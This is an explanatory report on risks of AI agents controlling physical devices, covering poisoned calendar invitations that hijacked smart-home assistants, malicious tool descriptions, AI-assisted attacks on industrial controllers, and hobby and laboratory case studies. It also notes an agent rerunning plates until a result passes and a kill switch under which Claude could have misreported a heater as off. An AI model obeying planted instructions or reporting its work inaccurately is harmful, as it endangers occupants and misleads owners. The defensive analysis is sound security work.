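The study covers 14 scenarios, most of them purely digital, such as stealing emails or deleting appointments. The researchers rated them using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact of an attack is its worst score for financial, operational, safety or privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment, expertise and preparation time the attacker needs. Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high risk or worse.

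| Scenario | Safety impact | Privacy impact | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Turning lights on or off | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | Negligible | Critical | Critical | Medium |

The windows are rated critical because of the privacy risk, since somebody could photograph the occupant through them. On safety alone, the risk of a burglar climbing in would be rated "very high". The moderate rating for the boiler is reasonable if the boiler has its own thermostat and safety valve. The same attack on a 500 W heater without a thermal cut-off would deserve a more severe rating.

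The last column is the researchers' estimate, not a test result. They assumed that an attacker facing a combination of defences would need a cluster of graphics chips, advanced knowledge of AI and several months of preparation. This assumption lowers the average likelihood score from about 2.5 to 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. If the preparation took less than a month, perhaps because a capable model helped the attacker, the score would rise to 1.33 and the risk for the windows would return to "high".

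Nassi and his co-authors reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. That June, Google said it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. It had validated these defences through internal testing. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) later analysed one of the study's calendar attacks, in which the assistant streamed video of the user, as a form of spyware. The poisoned invitation stays in the calendar, so it may take effect again when the user next asks about events. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the smart-home attacks on newer assistants. The original attacks targeted assistants running older models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, so the same invitations may well fail today. It is unknown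 whether Google's defences would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

### The confused deputy

Google had already tried to contain this kind of attack. Only a central model could start the specialised agents, such as those for the calendar and the home, and the agents did not share their working text. But the central model read the calendar agent's output and could then start the home agent.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

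A hijacked agent still has the authority its owner gave it. When it tells a smart lock to open, the lock accepts its credentials because they are valid. The command comes from the usual account on the usual computer, so there is no unfamiliar login, which is often how a stolen password is detected. The lock's log will correctly show that the owner's agent opened the door. Stronger authentication cannot solve this problem because it confirms that the agent sent the command, but not whether an attacker planted the instruction to send it.

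The harm then depends on how much the agent is allowed to do. Programs usually prove their permissions with an access token, a string of characters that the service checks. If the drying box is connected to a home-automation hub that issues one token for the whole house, the agent that switches the heater can also unlock the front door and turn off the alarm. The owner may not notice that the agent has this access, because it never uses it in normal operation.

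Tool descriptions can also contain planted text. Because the model reads them all before it handles the owner's first request, a malicious MCP server can influence how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls that server's tools. An owner who adds a stranger's weather tool to the agent that runs the drying box is therefore trusting that stranger with the heater. The 2025 MCP specification requires clients to treat tool annotations, which describe a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. But the model still has to read a tool's description to use it, and a server can change the description after the owner has approved it.

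### What physical access adds

After an ordinary account compromise, the owner changes the password, revokes the tokens and restores whatever the attacker deleted. These steps can't undo the theft of data, but they stop the attacker from doing more through that account. When an agent controls hardware, revoking its token can make things worse. If the agent has closed the relay with `set_pin`, revocation leaves the relay closed and stops the agent from opening it.

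Changes made by a hijacked agent can remain after the session ends. The agent may have raised a thermostat's target temperature, added an entry code to a lock or installed a script that runs every night. The owner has to check each device, preferably in person, because the attacker may also control what the agent reports.

Locks and alarms differ from heaters because their danger comes from what other people do next. Nassi and colleagues rate the operational impact of an open window as minor because the user can easily close it, but a burglar may already have entered by then. A disabled smoke alarm has no visible effect until there is a fire.

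An attacker can also choose when to cause a fault. Many safety arguments rely on accidental faults rarely coinciding with each other or with an empty house. Two independent sensors are unlikely to fail on the same night by chance, but an agent that can disable one can often disable both. Limits designed for the worst possible timing, such as the firmware's cap of six minutes' heating in any twenty, are more robust. A watchdog doesn't protect against this, because a hijacked agent can keep resetting it.

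### Attackers with their own agents

An attacker can use their own agent instead of hijacking someone else's. This requires no prompt injection, but the agent must first get into the network and gain control of the equipment. A hijacked agent already has the owner's access, so patches and strong passwords protect much less against it than against an attacker's own agent.

Much operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, is specialised. Attackers used to have to learn how each installation worked, which offered some protection. Tests in 2026 suggest that this protection is disappearing.

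The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. After an initial breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Eight scenarios in one laboratory show that current models can do this, but not how often they would succeed at a working plant.

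The security company Frenos tested only planning, but on a larger scale. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models made 2,520 attempts to construct complete attack plans from information about a target. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, and a plan that looks complete may still fail on real equipment. But the researchers used a fairly simple harness, and a better one might have raised the scores.

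In January 2026, an attacker who had broken into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to investigate the network. With Claude's help, the attacker identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment. The security company Dragos disclosed the case, which Alspach (2026) describes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*.

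In August, US agencies warned of a wider campaign against a common family of PLCs. Attackers were using AI to write tools that looked like legitimate monitoring software, according to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The targets included energy, water, chemical and food facilities, and some of the targeted PLCs are safety controllers. The agencies think the activity is probably preparation for later disruption, and say it could cause injuries and equipment damage. So far the campaign has mainly been reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

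In these cases the models worked for attackers, or for testers acting as attackers. None involved an industrial plant's own agent following text that an attacker had inserted. The cases still matter to anyone who runs an agent, because a model that can work out unfamiliar equipment for an attacker can also do so after being hijacked, so its owner can't rely on it not knowing what is connected to pin 5.

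### Defences and their gaps

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. For the drying box, that would be a token that works only for this device and expires when the filament is dry, and a `set_temperature` tool capped at 45 °C. An attacker who hijacks the agent then can't reach anything else in the house. But the attacker can still misuse the access the task requires, for example by setting the box to 45 °C, which would ruin the wax parts. Range checks such as those in Yang's Device Context Protocol have the same gap, since a planted command can be well formed.

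Another defence is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the supplier's email but has no tools, and it may return only a temperature and a number of hours. Ordinary software checks that both are numbers within range, and a second model, which never sees the email, uses them to run the box. This stops planted instructions from reaching the second model, but an attacker can still get a false number through if it is within range. The separation is also harder to maintain for open-ended jobs, such as diagnosing a fault from logs, manuals and error messages.

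Nassi and his co-authors propose a less strict version, in which an assistant that has read outside material needs the user's confirmation before it starts another agent. This would have interrupted the attack on the windows. It relies on the user reading each request, and people who approve twenty harmless requests a day may stop reading them. The harness should also generate the confirmation text and include the actual command, because a hijacked model could describe "unlock the front door" as a routine calendar update.

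Network isolation keeps outsiders from reaching the device directly. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA urge owners to make their PLCs inaccessible from the internet, and warn that those who give contractors remote access may not realise that their equipment is exposed. IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards, divides networks into zones with controlled connections between them. Isolation is a strong defence against an attacker's own agent, but it does much less to protect an owner's agent that reads email and also has access to the control network, because the agent itself connects the two. Cutting the agent off from the internet closes that route, although planted text can still arrive in a manual or log file that somebody copies across.

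A thermal cut-off on a drying box prevents overheating whether the agent is following a planted instruction or making a mistake. A front-door lock has no equivalent safeguard, because opening is part of its normal use and a cut-off can't distinguish a burglar's request from the owner's. The simplest protection is to leave the lock off the list of devices the agent can control.

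## Hobby and home projects

At home, the owner usually decides alone what an agent can control, and nobody inspects the wiring. The parts are also cheap. M64GitHub's *WireClaw* presents an agent that runs on a five-dollar microcontroller and switches relays on request.

### What people connect

The best-known agent among hobbyists is OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the owner's computer. According to Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), it had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by February 2026. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the figure doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw or how many have connected it to a relay. There appears to be no first-hand count of hardware use.

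Many people run OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, whose pins make it easy to add a relay. The company that makes the boards gives a sample instruction for watering a plant, in which the owner tells the agent that a soil sensor is on pin 21 and a relay on pin 22, and asks it to read the moisture every hour and run the pump for three seconds. The instruction doesn't specify whether these are positions on the connector or GPIO numbers. An agent that follows it literally will also water the plant when the soil is already wet. If the agent switches the pump on and off in separate tool calls, nothing guarantees that the pump will run for only three seconds. A pump that moves two litres a minute delivers 100 ml in that time, but it can empty the whole reservoir if the agent stops between the two calls.

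The company recommends a separate board for OpenClaw because an agent on the owner's main computer could reach email and saved passwords. This is good advice, but it does not limit the agent's access to hardware wired to the separate board.

Other agents run on the microcontroller itself. CNX Software's *Espressif Systems ESP-Claw framework builds local AI agents for ESP32 devices* (2026) describes one from Espressif, which makes ESP32 chips. The owner describes the desired behaviour in a chat, and the chip stores the result as fixed rules that run without the model. ESP-Claw's *Chat to Build* adds that the device calls the language model when an event matches no rule, so the model handles the situations nobody planned for. In a project from the electronics supplier DFRobot, ESP-Claw switches a small DC pump through a normally open relay, which stops the pump if the relay loses power.

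WireClaw divides the work in a similar way. In a tutorial, DroneBot Workshop, a site for electronics hobbyists, installed it on an ESP32 and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. The owner can refer to a device by name or write "Set GPIO pin 10 low". The chip continuously checks its stored rules, which survive a restart. The tutorial mentions no approval step and no limit on how long an output may stay on.

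These rules can leave a heater on because each one fires once, when its condition becomes true, and can't fire again until the condition has cleared. Suppose the drying box has one rule that closes the heater's relay below 29.5 °C and another that opens it above 30.5 °C. The box warms up, and the second rule opens the relay. If somebody then asks for the heater in the chat while the box is at 31 °C, the relay closes, but the second rule doesn't fire again because the temperature is still above 30.5 °C. The box passes 60 °C about 26 minutes later. An ordinary thermostat avoids this because it turns the heater off at any check where the temperature is too high.

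A smart-home hub can give an agent access to much more than one board. Home Assistant, free software for running such a hub, can expose devices to language models through the Model Context Protocol, and the owner chooses which ones. Some users have connected potentially dangerous equipment. *Automating My Gas Fireplace with Home Assistant and Shelly* describes a gas fireplace on a relay, with two thermostats and several safety automations. The project involves no AI agent, but one with access to the whole hub could light the fire. The poisoned calendar invitations worked because an assistant had this kind of access.

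### Sol the tomato plant

Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, put Claude in charge of a tomato plant named Sol for about 100 days. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a third-party retelling, dates the run from 24 November 2025 to 4 March 2026. It lists a grow light, a heat mat, two fans, a water pump and a humidifier under Claude's control. Claude also had a camera and two soil probes. It usually gave the plant 200 ml of water at a time. By the end, Sol had six to eight ripe tomatoes.

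*Claude is growing a tomato plant* reports that Claude woke about every 30 minutes, while HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes. Claude chose the interval itself. In *CLAUDE + SOL*, DeVido (@d33v33d0) explains that Claude ended each cycle by calling a "sleep" tool with the length of the pause and a summary of what it had observed and done. The harness then discarded everything else from that cycle. At half-hour intervals, 100 days is 4,800 cycles, far too many for a model to keep in full, but Claude lost any detail it left out of its summaries.

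The equipment failed at least once. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the abstract of a talk by DeVido, calls it the "Day-30 crash". The retelling dates it to Day 34 and attributes it to a recursion error (a function repeatedly calling itself) on the Arduino microcontroller. When Claude came back online, every device was off and the plant was wilting in the dark. Claude switched on the light, heat mat and fan, then watered the plant, and the leaves recovered.

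Vedhathiri writes in *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support* that Claude stabilised the plant within minutes, probably measured from when Claude was running again. In a journal written at the end of the project, Claude mentions 14 hours of darkness, which the retelling treats as the same failure. If so, Claude missed about 28 of its usual checks. The 14-hour figure is Claude's recollection from its own summaries, so it may be wrong.

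It isn't clear what restarted the system. DeVido writes that Sol had "no safety net", but in the abstract of his talk he credits a "guardian daemon for fail-safe recovery". This daemon, a program that runs in the background, presumably restarted whatever had stopped, which Claude could not have done while offline. The failure was fairly mild, since a tomato plant can survive a night without light. If the crash had left the pump on, restarting Claude 14 hours later would not have helped much.

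Sol shows that a language model can run a slow process for months without killing a plant. DeVido didn't grow a second plant with a timer and a moisture switch for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much Claude contributed. Success was also valuable publicity. Semafor reports that fans created a cryptocurrency named after Sol, which reached a market value of $1 million, and that DeVido says the proceeds fund his tomato project.

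### A 2 kW heater in a plant-tissue laboratory

A small home laboratory for growing plants from tissue offers better evidence, because its maker published the faults along with the logs. *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026) describes how the maker set up a Raspberry Pi in March 2026 to run Claude every 15 minutes. Two days later, the maker connected the room's electric radiator through a Shelly smart plug, which contains a relay and accepts commands over the home network.

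A short program on the Pi, rather than Claude, switches the radiator. It checks the temperature every 30 seconds and turns the radiator on below 22.6 °C and off above 23.0 °C. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that if Claude switched the radiator directly, making one decision every 15 minutes, the room could be too hot for 14 minutes before Claude noticed. Claude reviews the program's log and can edit its settings file, which holds the target temperature, the two thresholds and a switch for disabling the program.

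The maker wrote the program to turn the heater off on any fault it could detect, including an unreadable settings file, a crash of the program itself, or a sensor reading more than five minutes old. Within minutes of its first start, the program rejected a reading of 18.1 °C and kept the heater off, because the sensor board had stopped sending data at 16:50, nearly seven hours earlier. Claude reported this correctly and did not intervene.

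The old reading was stuck at 18.1 °C and would never have reached 23.0 °C, so once the program turned the heater on, it would never have turned it off. This is a worse danger than the one the maker describes, which is that the heater would have turned on needlessly. A separate display showed 20.8 °C, so the room did need heat.

Restarting the sensor board didn't help because the problem was a loose wire. The maker pushed the wire back in by hand, and the readings returned. According to the post, an automatic restart would have rebooted the board every ten minutes without fixing anything.

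One of the listed fail-safes can't work as written. The program is supposed to turn the heater off if the plug is unreachable, but in that case it can't send the command. The same problem arises if the Pi freezes or loses power while the relay is closed. Home Assistant users worry about this too. *Shelly + ESPHome to act as a thermostat in case HA crashes* repeats a warning that a boiler might keep heating if the hub went down.

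*Making a mechanical thermostat a bit less dumb* proposes a remedy that its author had not yet built. The relay has its own 30-minute countdown, and the hub repeats the "on" command every 20 minutes for as long as the room needs heat. If the hub crashes, the relay opens when the countdown ends. The relay is the right place for this watchdog, although 30 minutes would be too long for the drying box.

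### The overheated plug

The smart plug soon began to drop off the network, eventually about once an hour. *The Shelly Problem* (2026) explains that the plug was overheating, although the fault looked like a Wi-Fi problem. The radiator drew 2,014 W, which was within the plug's 2,500 W rating, but the small case could not get rid of the heat, and the temperature inside reached 85.7 °C. The plug's thermal protection shut it down for about 18 minutes at a time, and then it restarted and heated up again.

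The thermostat program and Claude controlled the temperature of the room. Neither was designed to protect the plug, which overheated while the room was comfortable. The plug's protection was also software. After a firmware update, the crashes went from two a day to one an hour, and the maker suspects that the update lowered the temperature at which the plug shuts down. Raising that temperature would have been more dangerous and harder to notice.

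The maker solved the problem by turning the radiator down to 1,250 W. Heat in a resistance rises with the square of the current, so this setting produced 39% as much heat in the plug's contacts and wiring. The plug's temperature levelled off at about 60 °C, and it did not crash in the next 21 hours. However, the longer heating periods dried out the air, and the humidity was in its target range only 52% of the time, compared with almost 97% the day before. The laboratory did not yet contain any plant cultures that the dry air could have harmed.

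The earlier post had described one setting as Claude's kill switch. The maker wanted the plug to cool down before changing this setting. A script wrote "disabled" into the settings file and opened the relay, but the thermostat program closed the relay again before the script's next check. Claude could have edited the file, seen the correct value and wrongly reported that the heater was off. Stopping the thermostat program completely did work. Anyone who relies on such a switch should test it while the heater is running and watch the power draw.

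On the same day, the room cooled from 22.8 °C to 20.1 °C over about ten hours while the relay was on. A housemate had turned the radiator off at its own switch. The thermostat program couldn't detect this, and the account mentions no alert from Claude, which should have reviewed the log about 40 times in that period. The plug measures power, so a reading near zero would have revealed the problem within a minute. The maker suggests a rule that reports a fault if an hour of heating does not raise the temperature.

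Claude also failed to write a daily summary. The instruction was in a reference file that Claude reads, but not in the task prompt that starts each cycle. Claude followed only the prompt, and moving the instruction there fixed the problem. A missing summary is harmless, but an owner might easily put "never heat above 25 °C" in the same reference file and assume that Claude will follow it as reliably as the prompt.

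The temperature control itself worked well. The room had the right temperature and humidity 22.9% of the time before the thermostat and 96.7% of the time on the first full day with it. This improvement is mainly due to the simple program, which controlled all the switching.

### RealWorldClaw and the missing limits

Some projects have no such program between the model and the relay. RealWorldClaw is a skill for controlling ESP32 hardware, including relays and servo motors, and is available on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for OpenClaw. The automated audit on ClawHub's *RealWorldClaw* page lists one high-severity finding and three medium-severity findings.

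The high-severity finding concerns a command called `monitor`, which keeps comparing sensor readings with a set of rules and sends a command whenever a rule matches. It doesn't ask for approval, check the action or limit how often it repeats, so a relay could wear out within days if a reading hovered around a threshold. Another command, `act`, switches a device immediately, with no confirmation, trial mode or interlock. The remaining findings are that the skill doesn't warn about physical consequences and doesn't declare permissions it needs.

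All 66 antivirus products that scanned the RealWorldClaw skill found it clean, because antivirus software looks for malicious code and the skill openly does what it was written to do. ClawHub advises owners to start with harmless loads, keep relays and servos away from hazardous equipment, and require human approval before either command runs. The audit examined software and documentation, so it does not show that anyone has been hurt or that a device has broken.

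ZeroClaw, another open-source agent, is more cautious. It can reach only the devices its owner has listed, and it always asks a person before writing new firmware to a Raspberry Pi Pico. The *Hardware subsystem* page of its documentation warns that hardware tools "can brick things", meaning they can leave a device unable to start, and recommends hiding these tools from the model when messages arrive through untrusted chat channels. These warnings cover damage to boards and sensors, and leave the owner responsible for any heater or pump connected through a relay.

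The table compares six projects, and "not stated" means that the descriptions cited here do not give the information.

| Project | What the agent can switch | Mains voltage | Where limits apply | Watchdog | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Light, heat mat, fans, pump, humidifier | Not stated | Not stated | A "guardian daemon", details not stated | None |
| Plant-tissue laboratory | Settings of a thermostat for a 2 kW radiator | Yes, 240 V | Thermostat program and smart plug | Rejects old readings; no timer in the plug mentioned | None mentioned |
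| Raspberry Pi's OpenClaw example | Relay and pump | Not stated | Only in the prompt (three seconds) | Not stated | Not stated |
| WireClaw | Pins, including relays | Not in the tutorial | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| RealWorldClaw | Relays, servos, LEDs, buzzers | Depends on the load | None found by the audit | No fail-safe found for automatic rules | None |
| ZeroClaw | Pins and firmware of listed boards | Depends on the load | List of permitted devices | Not stated | Always for flashing a Pico, otherwise depends on settings |

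Only the plant-tissue laboratory explains what happens when readings stop. Some projects enforce limits in firmware. *Clawrophyll* (samy_alxndr, 2026) is a talking houseplant whose agent operates a small pincer within such limits, though the project page doesn't list them. Some ESP32 software for agents also has a fixed list of permitted pins and a timer that turns each output off, and the model can't change either.

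### A certified heater and a hobby relay board

A shop-bought heater has protections that its owner may never notice. If the model is certified, an independent laboratory has tested the design, including with faults such as a blocked air outlet. Somebody who takes out its 500 W element and connects it to a hobby relay board loses most of this protection.

| What can go wrong | Typical certified heater | Same element on a relay board |
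|---|---|---|
| A towel blocks the air | A thermal cut-off stops the current | The element keeps heating |
| The heater falls over | A tilt switch opens, or the cut-off limits the heat | The element keeps heating |
| A person touches it | A case covers the live parts | Screw terminals may be exposed at mains voltage |
| Somebody pulls the cable | A clamp takes the strain | The wire may come out and touch something else |
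| The switch sticks | The cut-off still works | Nothing else opens the circuit |
| A connection gets hot | The maker chose heat-resistant parts and tested them | The board may be in a wooden or 3D-printed box |

The last row is easy to underestimate. A connection with resistance $R$ turns electrical power into heat at the rate

$$P = I^2R.$$

A loose screw terminal with a resistance of 0.5 ohms would produce 2.4 W of heat at the drying box's 2.2 A. At the 8.4 A that the laboratory's radiator drew, it would produce 35 W, about as much as a small soldering iron, in a space the size of a fingertip. The current and air temperature would both be normal, so neither a fuse nor a thermostat would react.

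The owner can add some of these protections, starting with a thermal cut-off, a closed metal case and a cable clamp. It is usually safer to leave the heater intact, so that it keeps its own case and cut-off, and plug it into a smart plug rated well above the heater's load, as the laboratory did. But manuals for portable heaters commonly warn against timers and remote switches, because the heater may be covered, for example with laundry, when it starts. An agent that controls the plug acts as a remote switch, and it may turn the heater on at a time when no person would. Certification also covers only the original product. Standards for appliance software apply to the controls inside the heater, and no testing laboratory has tested the heater together with the owner's agent.

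### Injuries, fires and damage

No injuries or fires were reported in the home projects described here. The clearest case of damage involves a 3D printer. In *Thanks a lot Claude*, Walklate (2026) describes how an Anycubic Kobra S1 stopped working and its owner, after getting no answer from the manufacturer, tried to repair its software with Claude's help. The printer ended up "hard bricked", or unable to start, but Walklate later recovered it. It was already faulty when Claude got involved, so Claude may not have caused the failure. Even so, an agent with full access to a printer can affect its hardware as well as its files. The nozzle heats to over 200 °C, and the firmware usually provides much of the protection against overheating.

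The lack of reported fires is weak evidence that the risk is low. Hobbyists have no duty to report accidents, and the projects they publish are mostly ones that work. After a fire, an investigator might find a burned relay and record an electrical fault. The investigator may not record whether a person, a timer or a language model had closed the relay, and the fire may have destroyed the logs on the Raspberry Pi.

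These projects have also run for too little time to reveal rare accidents. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate and none happens in $N$ years of operation, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about $3/N$ a year. Ten projects that each ran for 100 days, as Sol did, would add up to 2.7 years. Even if none of them had a fire, that record could not rule out a rate of one fire per year of operation. If a thousand heaters ran for a year without a fire, the true rate could still be three fires per thousand heaters a year, which would be alarming for a household appliance.

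Near misses are more common than fires, so records of them would be more useful. The plant-tissue laboratory had three near misses within about two days: an old sensor reading, an overheating plug and a kill switch that didn't work. They are public only because the maker kept detailed logs and was willing to publish the mistakes.

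## Laboratories, factories and utilities

Companies and research institutes often give agents less freedom than hobbyists do. Some agents only advise, and a person decides whether to act. Others write programs that engineers can test before a machine runs them, or choose targets for a conventional controller. Fewer command equipment directly, and laboratories have gone furthest in allowing this. The best-known industrial products mostly answer operators' questions or help engineers write code.

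### Advice and typed instructions

Tecan, which makes liquid handlers, has an advisory tool called Introspect AI. R&D World describes a demonstration in which the tool analysed 28 days of data from a fleet of instruments and linked higher operating temperatures to more failures in detecting liquid levels. Before a run, a scientist can ask what caused past errors on a particular instrument. In one case the tool pointed to spikes in humidity. Users can then set it to alert them if the same conditions recur. Wrong advice wastes some of the scientist's time but does not make the instrument move.

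Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has a project called AutoLabs. PNNL's *Automated Chemical Experiment Design* describes how a group of agents in the project turns a chemist's requirements into specifications for robotic hardware. PNNL also has a robotic arm that takes typed instructions. According to Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment*, teaching a robot to move a beaker used to take a software engineer months, and the director of PNNL's robotics centre can now type a sentence and watch the arm do the job. A chemist can read a specification before any hardware acts on it, but typing an instruction directly to the arm leaves no time for a similar check unless the laboratory adds a pause.

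Language models have already controlled experiments directly. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* cites Coscientist, a GPT-4-based system that designed, planned and carried out experiments in six tasks, including optimising a chemical reaction. Its developers published it in *Nature* in December 2023.

### Carnegie Mellon's discarded plate

Carnegie Mellon's MHS pilot, which included the six induced faults described earlier, is a more recent example. noze lists the equipment as a CyBio FeliX liquid handler, a Varioskan LUX plate reader, a Spinnaker robotic arm and several cameras, spread over three computers with incompatible interfaces. A scheduler that monitors a folder for job files controls the arm. The liquid handler accepts commands only through a Windows scripting interface. The plate reader has no programming interface, so its driver has to operate the on-screen buttons.

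Writing the drivers and the software that coordinates them took about eight hours, whereas a vendor usually needs several weeks. The vendor probably spends some of those weeks on testing and documentation that can't be done in eight hours. A driver that works through on-screen buttons can also break when a software update moves a button or opens an unexpected window.

The experiment measured a dose-response curve, which shows how the effect of a substance changes with its concentration. The researchers used a coloured dye instead of a drug to make the demonstration safe and easy to see. On the first plate, the highest concentration was 200 micrograms per millilitre. The strongest samples saturated the measurement, and the fitted curve had an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for) below 0.9. Without human intervention, the agent discarded the plate, halved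 the top concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result.

An expert would probably have made the same decision, and Carnegie Mellon had designed the workflow to allow it. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* objects that the published account does not describe how the team set the limits of this freedom. Judging a measurement, using up another plate and changing the experiment are separate permissions, and a laboratory may want to grant only some of them. The choice matters little when the sample is dye, but there may not be enough of a patient's sample for a second plate.

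Rerunning until the fit is good can also produce misleading results. Suppose an assay is so unreliable that only one plate in five passes the threshold, and only by luck. An agent allowed to use up to five plates will get a passing result 67% of the time. A laboratory can guard against this by fixing the number of reruns in advance and keeping the rejected data. Someone should also review the rejected data, because a substance whose real effect doesn't follow the expected curve would fail the same test.

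### Where people still do the work

Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including writing the drivers. Earlier attempts at automation there had taken weeks and failed. His setup includes a dashboard for monitoring the instruments remotely and a robotic arm that passes plates to a liquid handler without collisions.

Song also had an agent supervise qPCR, a reaction that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. Anthropic describes an agent that halts the reaction at the right moment, but *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes one that recognises the pattern and then asks the researcher whether to stop. Asking keeps the decision with a person, but the reaction may continue until they answer. Each cycle can at most double the DNA, so if a cycle takes two minutes and the researcher answers after ten minutes,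 the sample could contain up to 32 times as much DNA as when the agent asked.

Accounts of another pilot, at Tetsuwan Scientific, differ in a similar way. A camera there detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Anthropic says the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's own account adds that the system messaged a human operator, who carried the plate to the centrifuge and back. If this had happened at night with nobody there to carry the plate, the recovery would have stopped after the message was sent.

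In the Automata demonstration described earlier, the system recovered from an error without an operator. A robotic arm went to collect a rack of tubes, but the rack wasn't there. Claude used cameras on the bench to locate it in a centrifuge, and proposed that the arm move it to the scanner and retry the scan. A camera check confirmed the result before the run continued. About 80% of robotic-arm errors are linked to misplaced labware, according to the company's data, so the problem is worth working on. But one demonstration doesn't show what share of those errors the system can fix, or how often it would pick up the wrong rack.

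Most other suppliers were at an earlier stage when Anthropic opened the MHS preview in August 2026. QIAGEN had a proof of concept on a machine that purifies DNA and RNA. Doosan Robotics was testing its robot arms, Tecan was adding support to a liquid handler, and Danaher was exploring possible uses. Amazon Web Services planned to give participants a private, pre-release version of Strands Robots, a library that connects agents to robots.

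Connecting an agent to a robot may soon take little work. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* gives an example in which a few lines of code let an agent drive a UR10e, an industrial arm that can lift 12.5 kg. The library's developers promise that people can take the same code from a laptop prototype to production. This is convenient, but much of what makes an arm safe in production, such as fences, light curtains and tested stopping distances, isn't in the code.

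Agents will likely get more direct control of hardware. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects many tests this year of language models that operate a robot as a tool. He thinks the usual objections, that the models are too slow and understand space and physical causes poorly, are beginning to weaken.

### What automation suppliers offer

By 2025, most large automation suppliers had added language models to their software. Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Beckhoff had assistants that write or explain code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Siemens's assistant works inside TIA Portal, which engineers use to configure the company's controllers. ABB's Genix Copilot answers questions about plant data. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, Honeywell tested an assistant that warns control-room staff of developing problems.

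With these products, a person reviews the model's output before it affects the process. An engineer reads the code, tests it and loads it into the PLC, or an operator decides how to respond to a warning. The protection depends on how careful this review is. An assistant can write several hundred lines of code in a minute, and an engineer may need an hour or more to check them properly. In May 2025, Siemens announced agents meant to complete whole engineering tasks rather than answer single questions, which leaves fewer occasions for a person to check the work.

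Software can do part of the review. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, had language models write PLC programs and gave the models any errors found by a compiler and a model checker, a tool that tests whether a program can ever reach a forbidden state. The success rate rose from 47% to 72%. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study, but a model checker still tests only for the forbidden states that somebody has listed, such as "heater on while the sensor is disconnected".

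Utilities have also started by using AI to find information rather than to control equipment. In late 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric introduced a generative AI tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The tool searches the plant's many technical documents and does not operate any equipment.

### Tools that write to a live controller

An agent can reach industrial controllers without a product from any of these suppliers. Independent developers have published MCP servers for Modbus and OPC UA, two common protocols for exchanging data with industrial equipment. One Modbus server, by Kukapay, offers tools named `write_coil` and `write_register` as well as tools for reading.

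A coil is a single on/off value in the controller's memory, and a register is a 16-bit number. The core of a Modbus request to switch a coil on takes five bytes: one for the operation, two for the address and two for the value. The request contains no unit or permitted range, and traditional Modbus has no way to check who sent it. `write_coil` is therefore an industrial version of `set_pin`, with up to 65,536 addresses instead of a handful of pins.

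Suppose a PLC controls the drying box and stores the target temperature in a register. The operator's touchscreen accepts only values from 20 to 45 °C. An agent writes 450 to request 45 °C, as if the register counted tenths of a degree, but it counts whole degrees. The PLC accepts a target of 450 °C and keeps the relay closed, and the box heats toward 120 °C. The touchscreen would have rejected 450, but the agent's command bypassed it. The limit belongs in the PLC program, where it applies to every command.

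A programmable logic controller (PLC) normally rewrites its output coils on every scan, so its program may reverse an agent's command within a few milliseconds. An agent that keeps trying may turn to forcing, a function in most PLC programming software that holds an input or output at a chosen value, whatever the program calculates. Engineers use it to test wiring, for instance. Forcing an output overrides any interlock in the program, and forcing a temperature input can hide overheating from the controller.

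Some MCP servers connect agents to PLC programming software such as CODESYS, where an agent can edit and compile a project. Loading the compiled project into a running controller is a separate step. Before connecting an agent, the owner should check whether the server can load projects into the controller and whether it can force values.

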